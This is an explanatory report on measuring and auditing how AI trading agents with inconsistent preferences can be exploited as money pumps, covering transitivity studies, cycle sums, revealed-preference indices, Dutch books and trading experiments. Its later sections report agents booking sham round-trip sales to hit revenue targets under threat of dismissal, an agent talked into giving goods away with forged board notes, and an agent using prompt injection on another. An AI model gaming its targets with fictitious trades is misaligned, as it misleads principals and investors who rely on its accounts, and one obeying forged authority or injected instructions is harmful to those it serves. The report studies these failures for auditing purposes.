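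In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. The model followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of consistent rankings could account for just 13 sets.

A mixture of consistent rankings can fail to explain an agent's choices even when the majority choices contain no cycle. If an agent using such a mixture always chooses A over B and always chooses B over C, every ranking it uses must put A above C, so it cannot choose A over C only half the time. A mixture can also produce a majority cycle. For example, a mixture can explain an agent that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C only 40% of the time.

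Both studies found that one stable ranking often describes a model badly, but their results differ on whether each answer instead comes from one of several consistent rankings. That explanation did well in Chawla and colleagues' predictions and poorly in Wasson and colleagues' test. The studies used different models and questions, and neither covered goods for sale. For a builder, the safer conclusion is that removing random error will not necessarily leave a consistent agent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) offers a way to check a particular agent, by statistically comparing the single-ranking and multiple-ranking explanations with a model that permits any pattern of choices.

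### Whether more capable models have fewer cycles

Mazeika and colleagues made the most optimistic claim about cycles. They asked 23 models to compare outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test had fewer cycles in their preferences, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes were cyclic.

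Later work partly confirms this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single fitted ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of seven recent models' new choices on subjects including countries and government policies. The models' choices also passed the transitivity checks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used a more demanding design in which 20 models had to begin the task they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, more capable ones again had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

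Position bias accounts for some of that trend. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional work tasks. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero with the 13 models that remained. They still prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider choices incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for estimating how exposed an agent is to a counterpart that controls the order of the options. The cause matters when choosing a fix, though, because showing the agent both orders can cancel a position bias but doesn't remove a real cycle.

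An agent can also be exploitable even if its rate of cycles is low. Fifty goods make 19,600 groups of three, so a rate of 1% would mean 196 cyclic groups, and a counterpart needs only one. A ranking that predicts 94% of an agent's choices could still be wrong about the ones a counterpart would offer. A good ranking does not guarantee consistent prices either. Ford and colleagues found that no single set of dollar values fitted their models' answers.

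### How the test can mislead

Many apparent inconsistencies occur when an agent has little or no preference between two options. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked whichever came first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. The researchers conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, and treating that split as a tie made a single ranking fit the models' other choices much better.

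An auditor should still find the range of prices over which the agent treats the car and the money as tied, because a wide range could be exploited. If GPT-4o also picked whichever option was listed first at $2,500 and at $3,500, a counterpart could list the money first and buy the car for $2,500, then list the car first and sell it back for $3,500. The agent would lose $1,000.

Position bias can both create cycles and hide them. An agent that always picks the first option will produce a cycle if the auditor asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", but a consistent ranking if the last question is "A or C?" instead. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by 257 to 1. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

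Averaging over orders removes the bias but can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. An auditor should therefore check each order and wording separately before combining the results.

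Preferences may also change when the question doesn't resemble the real task. Asking an agent which of two products is better does not establish whether it would pay to swap one for the other. A model that says C is better than A might refuse to give up A and a dollar for C, which would protect it, or might accept a swap because the seller's message sounds urgent. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no reliable effect from using models' preferences to get better work out of them. The test should therefore include the agent's full instructions, its current holdings and offers in their usual format, and let the agent reason as it would in a live trade.

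An auditor who repeats a question too few times can't reliably tell a weak preference from its opposite. If an agent chooses A over B 60% of the time, ten questions will show a majority for B about 17% of the time and a tie another 20%. With a hundred questions, the chance of a majority for B falls to about 2%. Asking about all 190 pairs a hundred times each would take 19,000 questions, but an auditor can start by asking about each pair ten times in each order, then ask many more questions only about the pairs with close results.

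## Estimating how much money the inconsistencies expose

An agent with a single preference cycle among office laptops might lose $200 each time a counterpart trades it through the cycle. Another agent might have fifty cycles among brands of printer paper and lose three cents each time it is traded through one. Counting cycles would make the second agent look far worse, even though its principal has little money at risk.

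An agent can also lose money even if its preferences contain no cycles. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C. It would pay $10 to swap C for B and $10 to swap B for A, but it would accept $12 to swap A for C. A counterpart can pay it $12 to make that last swap, then sell it the two upgrades for $20. The agent ends up with A again and has lost $8.

### Cycle sums

The $8 is a cycle sum, the total an agent says it would pay for the swaps in one lap. Money the agent would have to receive counts as negative, so the sum here is −12 + 10 + 10. The earlier agent, which would pay up to $5, $4 and $0.50 for its three swaps, has a cycle sum of $9.50.

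The agent says it would pay w(X, Y) to swap X for Y. A single set of dollar values fits all its answers if each good X can be given a value v(X) such that w(X, Y) = v(Y) − v(X) for every swap. Such values exist exactly when the amounts around every cycle of swaps sum to zero, and Ford and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose the values exist. Then the sum for the lap from A to C to B and back to A is

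[v(C) − v(A)] + [v(B) − v(C)] + [v(A) − v(B)] = 0,

because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens in a lap of any length.

Now suppose instead that every cycle sum is zero. Let v(A) = 0, and for every other good X, let v(X) be the sum of the answers along any chain of swaps from A to X. Swapping X for Y and back is a cycle, so each answer is the exact opposite of the answer for the reverse swap. Going out along one chain and back along another is also a cycle, so both chains have the same sum and we can use either. Adding the swap from X to Y to a chain from A to X gives a chain from A to Y, so v(Y) = v(X) + w(X, Y), as required.

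The proof implies that if the answers for each swap and its reverse are exact opposites, an auditor can test whether one set of values fits all the answers by checking only the cycles of three goods that include one chosen good. With 20 goods, that is 171 cycles instead of 1,140.

A nonzero cycle sum does not always mean a loss. Suppose an agent would pay at most $10 to swap C for A but wants at least $14 to swap back. The round trip sums to −$4, so no single set of values fits both answers, but a counterpart can't profit from them. Human traders routinely keep margins like this. An agent that would pay $14 for the first swap and accept $10 to reverse it has a sum of +$4, and would lose up to $4 on every round trip.

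### Six models pricing flights, apartments and hotels

Real answers vary too much for every sum to be exactly zero, so Ford and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from the best single set of values. In July 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model read a short description of a customer, such as a traveller who mainly wanted a low fare, and answered on that customer's behalf. The items were 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, each room offered at three prices.

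The researchers asked each model for the most the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the customer was indifferent between it and another. They made 4,500 calls to each model, each in a separate session, and analysed the average answer to each question, so random variation between calls largely cancelled out.

Two tests checked the answers against each other. One of them, the path test, compares the answer for a direct switch with the sum of the answers along a detour. If a model's answers are $60 for moving directly from one flight to another, but $30 and then $45 for going through a third flight, the $15 difference is a cycle sum.

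The item-price test compares the two kinds of question. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight A and $250 for flight B. If A costs $220 and B costs $190, A is the better deal by $20. When asked to compare the offers directly, the model should answer that B's price must fall by $20 for the offers to be equally good. If it answers that B could cost $10 more and still match A, the two results differ by $30 and imply that different flights are the better deal.

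Five models gave answers that did not fit a single set of values in any of the nine combinations of customer and item type, and Qwen's answers did not fit in four of the nine. The misfit in the table is the root-mean-square gap between a model's average answers and the values that fit them best. Each range runs from the most consistent model to the least.

| Items | Misfit in dollars | Misfit as a share of price |
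|---|---|---|
| Flights | $8 to $18 | 2.1 to 5.0% |
| Apartments | $38 to $142 a month | 1.6 to 6.1% |
| Hotels | $104 to $247 a night | 18.9 to 44.9% |

The hotel figures may partly reflect the unusual offers, which included a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The sets of questions also differed, so Ford and colleagues warn against treating the table as a controlled comparison.

In the item-price test, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The preference reversed in one to six of the 48, so an agent would have picked a different offer depending on which question its builder asked. The path test produced disagreements in 6 to 69% of 96 comparisons but at most four reversals. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals on both tests.

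Splitting a change into small steps made the disagreement larger. The researchers divided two increases in apartment size and two changes in flight time into as many as sixteen steps each. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. For Claude Opus 4.8, it grew from 6% to 17%. A counterpart might therefore sell an upgrade in many small steps and buy it back in one, or do the opposite if the single step has the higher price. Four examples are weak evidence, but an auditor can easily run the same test on an agent.

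These percentages do not measure how much money a counterpart could collect. The gaps in individual answers may cancel out or add up over a lap, so a 20% misfit on a $550 room does not mean a loss of $110 per lap. The models also only stated amounts, and nobody offered them a trade. The analysis assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, and a customer with a firm budget could have good reasons to violate that assumption.

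The loss also depends on how the builder uses the answers. An agent that bases every trade on one stored list of item prices has cycle sums of zero, even if that list badly contradicts its answers to other questions. An agent that trades on answers to both kinds of question is more exposed to losses. In the flight example, the direct comparison implies that A is worth only $20 more than B, so the agent would swap A for B plus $21. Then, using its item prices, it would sell B for $251 and buy A back for $299. If the tickets were transferable, it would lose $27 on these trades.

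### What a purchase record reveals

An auditor can search an agent's purchase history for costly inconsistencies. If the agent buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, it reveals a preference for the basket it bought. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, an agent that reveals a preference for each basket in a chain over the next must never buy the last basket when the first would have cost less.

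Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure violations of this rule in money. For each purchase in the chain, they subtract what the next basket would have cost that day from what the agent paid, treating the first basket as the one after the last. The sum of these differences is what a counterpart could make by buying the baskets when they were cheaper and selling them to the agent. Dividing it by the agent's spending in the chain gives the money pump index.

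Kader's shopper paid $3 extra for one basket and later $2 extra for the other. That is $5 of the $20 spent on those two purchases, so the index is 25%. The full example includes a third purchase. The table shows the cost of each basket at each day's prices, with the shopper's purchases in bold.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| Day 2 | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
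| Day 3 | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

Baskets 2 and 3 form another cycle. The shopper paid $1 extra for basket 2 on day 2 and $2 extra for basket 3 on day 3, a total of $3 on $24 of spending, or 12.5%. All three purchases also form a cycle. The shopper paid $3 extra for basket 1 over basket 2, $1 extra for basket 2 over basket 3, and $3 extra for basket 3 over basket 1, a total of $7 on $35, or 20%. The purchases don't form a cycle in the opposite direction, because basket 3 was too expensive on day 1 for the shopper to have rejected it in favour of basket 1.

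Echenique and colleagues summarise a record by the average or median percentage over all its cycles, and the average here is about 19%. A principal should also look at the dollar amounts, because the cycle with the highest percentage yields $5, less than the $7 from the longer one.

The exact average is impractical to compute for long records because they contain too many possible cycles. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations per household, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Fast methods can determine whether a record breaks the axiom, but they don't give the average. In a comment published under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) therefore recommended reporting the largest and smallest index instead. Kader estimates the average by putting the purchases in random orders, drawing a batch of cycles from each, and correcting for short cycles coming up too often.

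Grocery data show that a count of violations may reveal little about how much money they expose. Echenique and colleagues examined the supermarket purchases of 494 households and found that 396 broke the axiom. But the index was typically around 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent $213. Errors in the recorded prices could have produced even that much. No one was actually collecting this money, and the researchers call their profiteer "a fictional character".

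Another common score, Afriat's efficiency index, can mislead auditors because it can miss large potential losses. It shrinks all of the agent's budgets by the same percentage until the violations disappear, and a score of 1 means that almost no shrinking was needed. Suppose an agent buys basket 1 for $1 when basket 2 also costs $1, then basket 2 for $1 when basket 3 also costs $1, and then basket 3 for $10 when basket 1 costs $1. If the budgets shrink even slightly, the agent can no longer afford the alternatives to its first two purchases. The violation disappears, so Afriat's index is 1. The money pump index is 75%, because a counterpart could make $9 on $12 of spending.

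According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the much older GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index in budgeting tasks, better than people in similar experiments. But those tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limits what the score shows. In another experiment described in the paper, models complied with the axiom much less when their instructions gave them a role such as "economist". Trading agents usually have a role too, so auditors should test them with that role in their instructions.

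### Rearranging the whole record

The total money pump avoids averaging over cycles. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine a counterpart who sells the agent the same baskets on the same days as in the record, but buys them in a cheaper order. Kader's shopper spent $35. The cheapest of the six possible orders is basket 2 on day 1, basket 3 on day 2 and basket 1 on day 3, which costs $8 + $8 + $12 = $28. The total money pump is $35 − $28 = $7. The counterpart must start with a basket 1 in stock and ends with one too.

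Matching baskets to days at the lowest total cost is an optimal transport problem, so a standard method, linear programming, can solve it without listing the cycles. Lanier and colleagues also proved that the total money pump is the smallest amount of value the agent could have wasted under any utility function in which a dollar is always worth the same.

Without that proviso, the measure can be positive even when the purchases are sensible. Suppose a shopper with $10 a day buys basket X for $10 when Y costs $4, and the next day buys Y for $10 when X costs $12. The purchases satisfy the axiom, because the shopper couldn't afford X on the second day. Buying the baskets in the opposite order would have cost $16 instead of $20, so the total money pump is $4. An auditor should check whether a budget limit, or a change in what the principal needed, explains the order before calling the money a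 loss.

Lanier and colleagues proved that a counterpart can make this money knowing only how often each price and each basket occurs, as long as prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern. In the long run, the counterpart's average profit is the same as if it had known the whole sequence in advance.

### Pricing inconsistent forecasts

An agent that bets on its forecasts can lose money when they contradict each other. The agent that lost $0.15 on its pair of rain tickets would lose $150 on a thousand pairs at the same prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that a counterpart can make the profit from a Dutch book as large as it likes by multiplying all the stakes. A measure of the loss therefore has to limit the bets somehow.

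Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, do this by letting prices move. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automatic dealer, which raises the price of a ticket as a trader buys and lowers it as the trader sells. A trader who moves the price from p to q earns log q − log p dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Their measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, that profit is

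−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a and b add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm equals 1 and the profit is zero. For the rain forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, the profit is about 2.3 cents, which the trader earns by moving both prices until they imply a 52.6% chance of rain.

The measure gives more weight to contradictions in confident forecasts. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for opposite outcomes total 110% and allow a profit of about one cent, which Paleka and colleagues chose as their threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of almost six cents. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached the threshold on 58% of the pairs of opposites that the researchers built from questions on forecasting sites.

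In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models gave probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Andrews and Sarkar kept prices fixed and capped the total payout on all the tickets at $1. Under that rule, the rain forecasts would yield 7.5 cents, from half a ticket on each outcome. The guaranteed profit from the stock forecasts averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent.

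In one of its worst cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A counterpart could buy a third of a ticket on each of the small ranges, sell a third of a ticket on the large one, and make 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure inconsistency rather than financial returns. A principal can estimate the possible loss by multiplying the profit per dollar by the largest total payout the agent may bet on. With a limit of $10,000, a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar becomes a loss of about $20, and 19.9 cents becomes about $2,000.

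A counterpart may be able to increase that loss by talking to the agent. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent. A stated gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had one of the largest effects, and irrelevant details increased the inconsistency up to tenfold. An auditor who tests an agent without such remarks could therefore greatly underestimate the loss.

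### From one lap to total exposure

A principal can combine the loss on each lap with the number of laps and the cost of running them:

**Exposure = (loss per lap × laps before detection) − the counterpart's costs**

This is the profit a counterpart could make from the agent. If it is negative, the counterpart would lose money by exploiting the agent. If it is positive, the principal should prepare to lose the whole amount inside the brackets, because the counterpart's costs don't reduce the principal's loss.

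In an invented example, a company's agent rents computing capacity and can swap between monthly contracts at three data centres, A, B and C. It would pay up to $50 to move from A to C, $40 to move from C to B, and $30 to move from B back to A, so the cycle sum is $120. The counterpart doesn't know the exact limits, so it cautiously charges $40, $30 and $20, and the company loses $90 per lap of the cycle. The counterpart can complete two laps a day, pays the marketplace $2 per swap, and has spent $500 finding the cycle.

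| | Company reviews trades weekly | Company reviews trades daily |
|---|---|---|
| Laps before detection | 14 | 2 |
| Company's loss | $1,260 | $180 |
| Counterpart's marketplace fees | $84 | $12 |
| Cost of finding the cycle | $500 | $500 |
| Exposure | $676 | −$332 |

The number of laps is usually the hardest figure to estimate. The agent might notice the pattern and stop, but until someone has tested that, the principal should assume the agent will keep going until the next review or the money runs out. A principal who doesn't know how closely a counterpart can guess the agent's limits should likewise use the full $120 per lap.

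Daily reviews make this attack unprofitable against a single company, but the counterpart can still profit by targeting many. Suppose 100 companies use the same agent with the same instructions. The counterpart pays the $500 once, then collects $18,000 from the companies and pays $1,200 in fees before the first daily review. It makes $16,300, although each company has lost only $180.

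## Testing the agent against real counterparts

An agent may not trade the way it answers questions, so an auditor has to make it actual offers to find out whether a measured inconsistency will cost the principal money.

### A scripted counterpart

The test starts from a cycle of preferences that the agent still reports after repeated questioning, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A short program plays the counterpart. It gives the agent A and $100, offers the three swaps of the money pump in order at $1 each, and then repeats the sequence. If the agent refuses an offer, the program makes the same offer again. The program stops after twelve offers in total. The price should be well below the agent's stated limit for each swap.

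A script is better than a second language model here, because a model might flatter, pressure or lie to the agent, and the auditor would not know which of these caused a loss. Every offer should use the same neutral wording and arrive through the channel the agent will use for real trades.

The auditor also needs two controls. One uses the same goods and price, but the program picks each offer at random from the two goods the agent doesn't hold. The other uses three goods the agent ranks consistently, D over E over F. The agent starts with D, and the program offers F, then E, then D, in the same pattern as the cycle. Here is what four imaginary agents would pay over twelve offers.

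| How the agent decides | Offers follow the cycle | Offers in random order | Consistently ranked goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its cyclic preferences | $12 | about $6 | $0 |
| Accepts everything | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Accepts 30% of offers at random | about $3.60 | about $3.60 | about $3.60 |
| By a stable ranking, with A and D at the top | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the agent with cyclic preferences pays more when the offers follow the cycle than when they come in random order. The counterpart gains the $6 difference by knowing the cycle. The agent that accepts every offer loses at least as much, but removing cycles from its preferences wouldn't help.

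Each version of the test should run both with and without a history of all the agent's earlier trades. Without the history, each offer comes in a new session that states only what the agent now holds. An agent that pays $12 without the history and $3 with it probably stopped trading when it noticed that A had come back. But an agent could also lose more with the history, if it treats accepting one offer as a reason to accept the next. Even an agent that normally keeps records should be tested without the history, because a counterpart may be able to start a new conversation at any time.

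Running each of the six versions 50 times takes at most 3,600 offers. If the agent never completes a lap in 50 runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would complete one in fewer than about 6% of runs.

The auditor should score the results by the principal's own valuation, written down before the test. The agent's valuation won't work, because an agent with cyclic preferences considers every swap in the cycle an improvement. Cash alone can also mislead, because an agent that stops partway round the cycle can keep more cash than one that completes it and still leave the principal worse off. Suppose the principal values A at $30, B at $28 and C at $25, and the agent starts with A and $100 and pays $1 per swap. If it stops after one swap, it has C and $99, and the principal has lost $6. If it completes the cycle, it has A and $97, and the principal has lost only $3.

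Testers should count completed laps separately. In a lap, the agent trades its way back to the goods it started with and ends up with less money. The amount lost is the same whatever the goods are worth, so a lap is a loss even if the principal's estimates of their value are wrong.

Some agents only buy, so a counterpart can't offer them swaps. To test these agents, the script can act as the reseller imagined by Lanier and colleagues, selling the agent whichever basket it wants that day and buying the other at market prices.

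### No known case of a drained agent

There seems to be no published experiment in which a counterpart repeatedly took money from an AI agent by trading it around a preference cycle. One may well exist, since new trading experiments appear often, but for now it is unknown how many times a current model would pay to go around the cycle.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) addresses a related question. Its experiment gives a language model a problem with a clear objective and several resources, then asks which resource in each pair it would prefer. If the answers form a cycle, the experimenters ask the model whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. The share of cycles that a model rejects is meant to measure how strongly it tends towards stable preferences. However, the model gives up nothing by saying yes, and a model that rejects a cycle when someone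 points it out might still pay to trade around the cycle when the offers come one at a time.

The other published experiments let agents trade with each other or with people. These counterparts are more realistic than a script, but they make the cause of a loss harder to identify.

### Selling bikes and swapping books

In Project Deal, the office market in which agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals, Anthropic ran four versions at once with the same people and belongings. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, including the one whose trades were real. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the model from that of the goods.

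People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In the mixed markets, the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller than when Haiku was, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions mattered less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

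These losses look like weak bargaining. Each agent bought or sold an item, and the experiment did not test whether the agent would then pay to reverse the deal. Inconsistent preferences could still have contributed, for example if Haiku's valuation of a bike drifted towards whatever price the other side named. An auditor could check this by asking the agent for its price limit before the conversation and again after a high or low opening offer. If the offer contains no new facts about the bike, the limit shouldn't change.

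The survey results are a reason not to judge an agent by how satisfied its principal is. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A principal who hasn't written down any valuations beforehand may have nothing to compare the result with.

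Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), included such a comparison. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45 for a typical agent. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right.

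According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. An agent can rank ten books without any cycles and still disagree with its principal about 18 pairs. It may then trade away a book its principal wanted for one its principal didn't, but it will never pay for a series of trades that leads back to the book it started with.

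The scripted test can detect this kind of loss if the agent in the control with consistently ranked goods starts instead with F, its least favourite. The agent then pays $2 to reach D and stops. Unless the principal values D at least $2 more than F, the agent has misunderstood what its principal wants.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books they ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

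The agent was generous because it also considered what happened to the other participants, which a list of books leaves out. In a trade record, that generosity could look like an inconsistency, because the agent gave up the book it ranked higher. Whether the principal wants to give up a better book for the sake of others is a separate question that the agent's instructions should settle.

### Overpaying in trading games

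Mispricing is easier to spot in games because the rules can state what things are worth. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) had models play a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which players trade resources, convert them into other resources, and use tokens called ships to bid for long-term assets. The agents' instructions listed a ship's value as about 1. GPT-4o-mini gave resources worth 3 for one ship and judged the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 offered resources worth 2 for a ship and called that fair. Qwen-Plus asked for resources worth 5.5 for one of its own ships, just after reading the listed value.

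An agent that always values a ship at 3 is probably overpaying, though the price may sometimes be right because ships win auctions, and its preferences are consistent. A counterpart could use an agent as a money pump only if the agent bought a ship for 3 and then, with nothing else changed, sold one for 2. Feng and colleagues picked out four exchanges and proposals by hand, and none shows the same agent doing both. Anyone with the complete game logs could search for such pairs.

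Some losses in the game were unrelated to valuations. One agent held a scarce token that several players wanted, but it accepted the first offer as reasonable without asking whether anyone would pay more. Feng and colleagues call this passive bargaining. The models they tested, which also included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the strongest available.

In another game, an agent did something closer to money-pumping itself. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) reports on 242 games in which players auction animal cards, bargain over them and try to collect sets of four. Seven inexpensive language models played against each other and against three simple hand-written programs. An auction with a standing bid ends only when every bidder passes in the same round. In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds, although nobody was bidding against it.

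If the agent had also passed at 10, the auction would have ended at that price. Instead, it accepted a series of small increases that added 840 coins to the price of the same card, without any other player having to act. The agent may have been responding to its own last bid as though a rival had made it. Its choice would then depend on who it took the bidder to be. This is not a preference cycle, because only one good is involved.

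The raises could also have been deliberate. Müller and Müller suggest that the model may have placed a high value on the card or expected a rival to join the bidding. It might also have bid high to discourage the auctioneer from keeping the card, which the rules allow if the auctioneer pays the highest bidder the amount of the bid.

How often an agent raises its own bid isn't enough to show whether it is making a mistake. Such raises made up 75% of DeepSeek V3.2's bids, but also 59 to 67% of the bids by the three programs, two of which outranked most of the models. An auditor can learn more by freezing an auction, labelling the standing bid as the agent's own, and asking the agent whether it wants to raise. If it now passes, it had lost track of who held the standing bid, and a clearer display may be enough to fix the problem. If it still raises, the auditor can change the auctioneer's right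 to keep the card and see whether the agent's decision changes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid more money than it had in 1.2% of auctions, while the programs never did. It also spent heavily on cards that it failed to assemble into sets, and finished last. In a typical game, it earned 0.23 points per coin, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. Its overbidding and poor purchases were failures of arithmetic and planning, which an agent without cyclic preferences could also make. Müller and Müller ran every model at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence of what a stronger agent would do with more time to think.

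### Two firms trading in a circle

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a simulated coffee trade. Six agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, starting with $7,000 each. Eight models took turns running one of the roasters, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

The best roaster, also run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 but at a higher reasoning setting, earned an average of $15,925, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. Part of the gap came from haggling. Sonnet's offers to the farms averaged 15% below the asking price, compared with 2 to 9% below for the other models. It paid about $4 a kilogram for green coffee, and they paid $5 to $7. Differences this large can arise even when the losing agents' preferences are consistent.

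The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told them they would lose the job if they missed it. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed that the two rivals sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. When a second instance of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two firms made this kind of trade in every run. In one run, each booked $30,000 of revenue at about 60 times the market price.

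Whether the trade happened depended on which model was the rival. When given the same revenue target, Kimi K3.1 Pro made the trade in all three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Sonnet replied that the exchange had "no real economic substance".

The two invoices cancel out, so neither firm loses money. The trade resembles a money pump only because coffee leaves each firm and comes back at absurd prices. Both agents were pursuing the target in their instructions, and their behaviour can be explained without a preference cycle. The trade mainly harms people who rely on the firms' accounts, such as investors. An auditor who searches trade records for goods that return to their first owner should therefore calculate each side's net cash before calling a trade a money pump.

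Trades like this can still hurt the principal in other ways. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters with a profit target of $8,000, each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each booked almost $12,000 of profit, because the coffee it had bought counted as stock rather than as an expense. One roaster later turned away both retailers' orders to protect this paper profit, explaining that roasting would use up the expensive coffee first.

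Sugiura and colleagues found that adding one sentence, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. That remedy makes sense for an agent pursuing a bad target, but it is less clear that it would help an agent with a preference cycle, which has no indication that it is doing anything wrong.

### Agents talked out of money and goods

Outside simulations, people have talked an agent into giving them goods. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, nicknamed Claudius, first used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to run a small shop in the company's office. It could search the web for products, email requests for physical help and keep notes on its balances. Anthropic later moved the experiment to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

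PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded the agent, Claudius, to cut every price to zero. They did so first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots", and then with forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

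The forged notes were deception, but the appeal to communist roots gave the agent no new information about the goods or their cost, so its preference for being paid was arguably unstable. Neither episode was a money pump, because the goods never returned to the shop.

An auditor can measure the effect of such talk by adding a speech before the twelve offers in the scripted test and leaving the offers unchanged. If the agent refuses the offers without the speech and accepts them with it, the speech caused the loss. The auditor can distinguish gullibility from unstable preferences by running separate tests with a false claim and with an appeal that makes no factual claims.

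Agents also try to manipulate each other. 凤凰网科技 describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, over the terms of agreements such as job contracts and leases. In one, an agent tried to get its counterpart to reveal private information by using a prompt injection, a message designed to make another model follow hidden or unauthorised instructions. A buyer's agent that reveals the most it is willing to pay will probably end up paying that much, even if its preferences are consistent.

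*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft Research simulation of a market with agents on both sides, found that leading models could serve their users well in ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. The failures included manipulation and speed bias. Speed bias is more likely to be an inconsistency in the agent's preferences, because a seller can win the sale by answering faster instead of charging less. An auditor can test for this by sending the agent the same two offers in both orders.

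## Checking and repairing valuations before the agent trades

An agent that decides every swap from one fixed list of dollar values cannot be led round a money pump. If testing reveals a costly cycle, the builder can therefore stop the agent from trading on its raw answers and make it trade on such a list. This takes five steps:

1. Ask the agent what it would pay for each swap, in both directions and in several wordings.
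2. Compute the list of values that comes closest to its answers.
3. Set a margin for error.
4. Refuse any offer that gains less than the margin according to the list.
5. Ask the principal about the pairs of goods where the answers and the list disagree badly.

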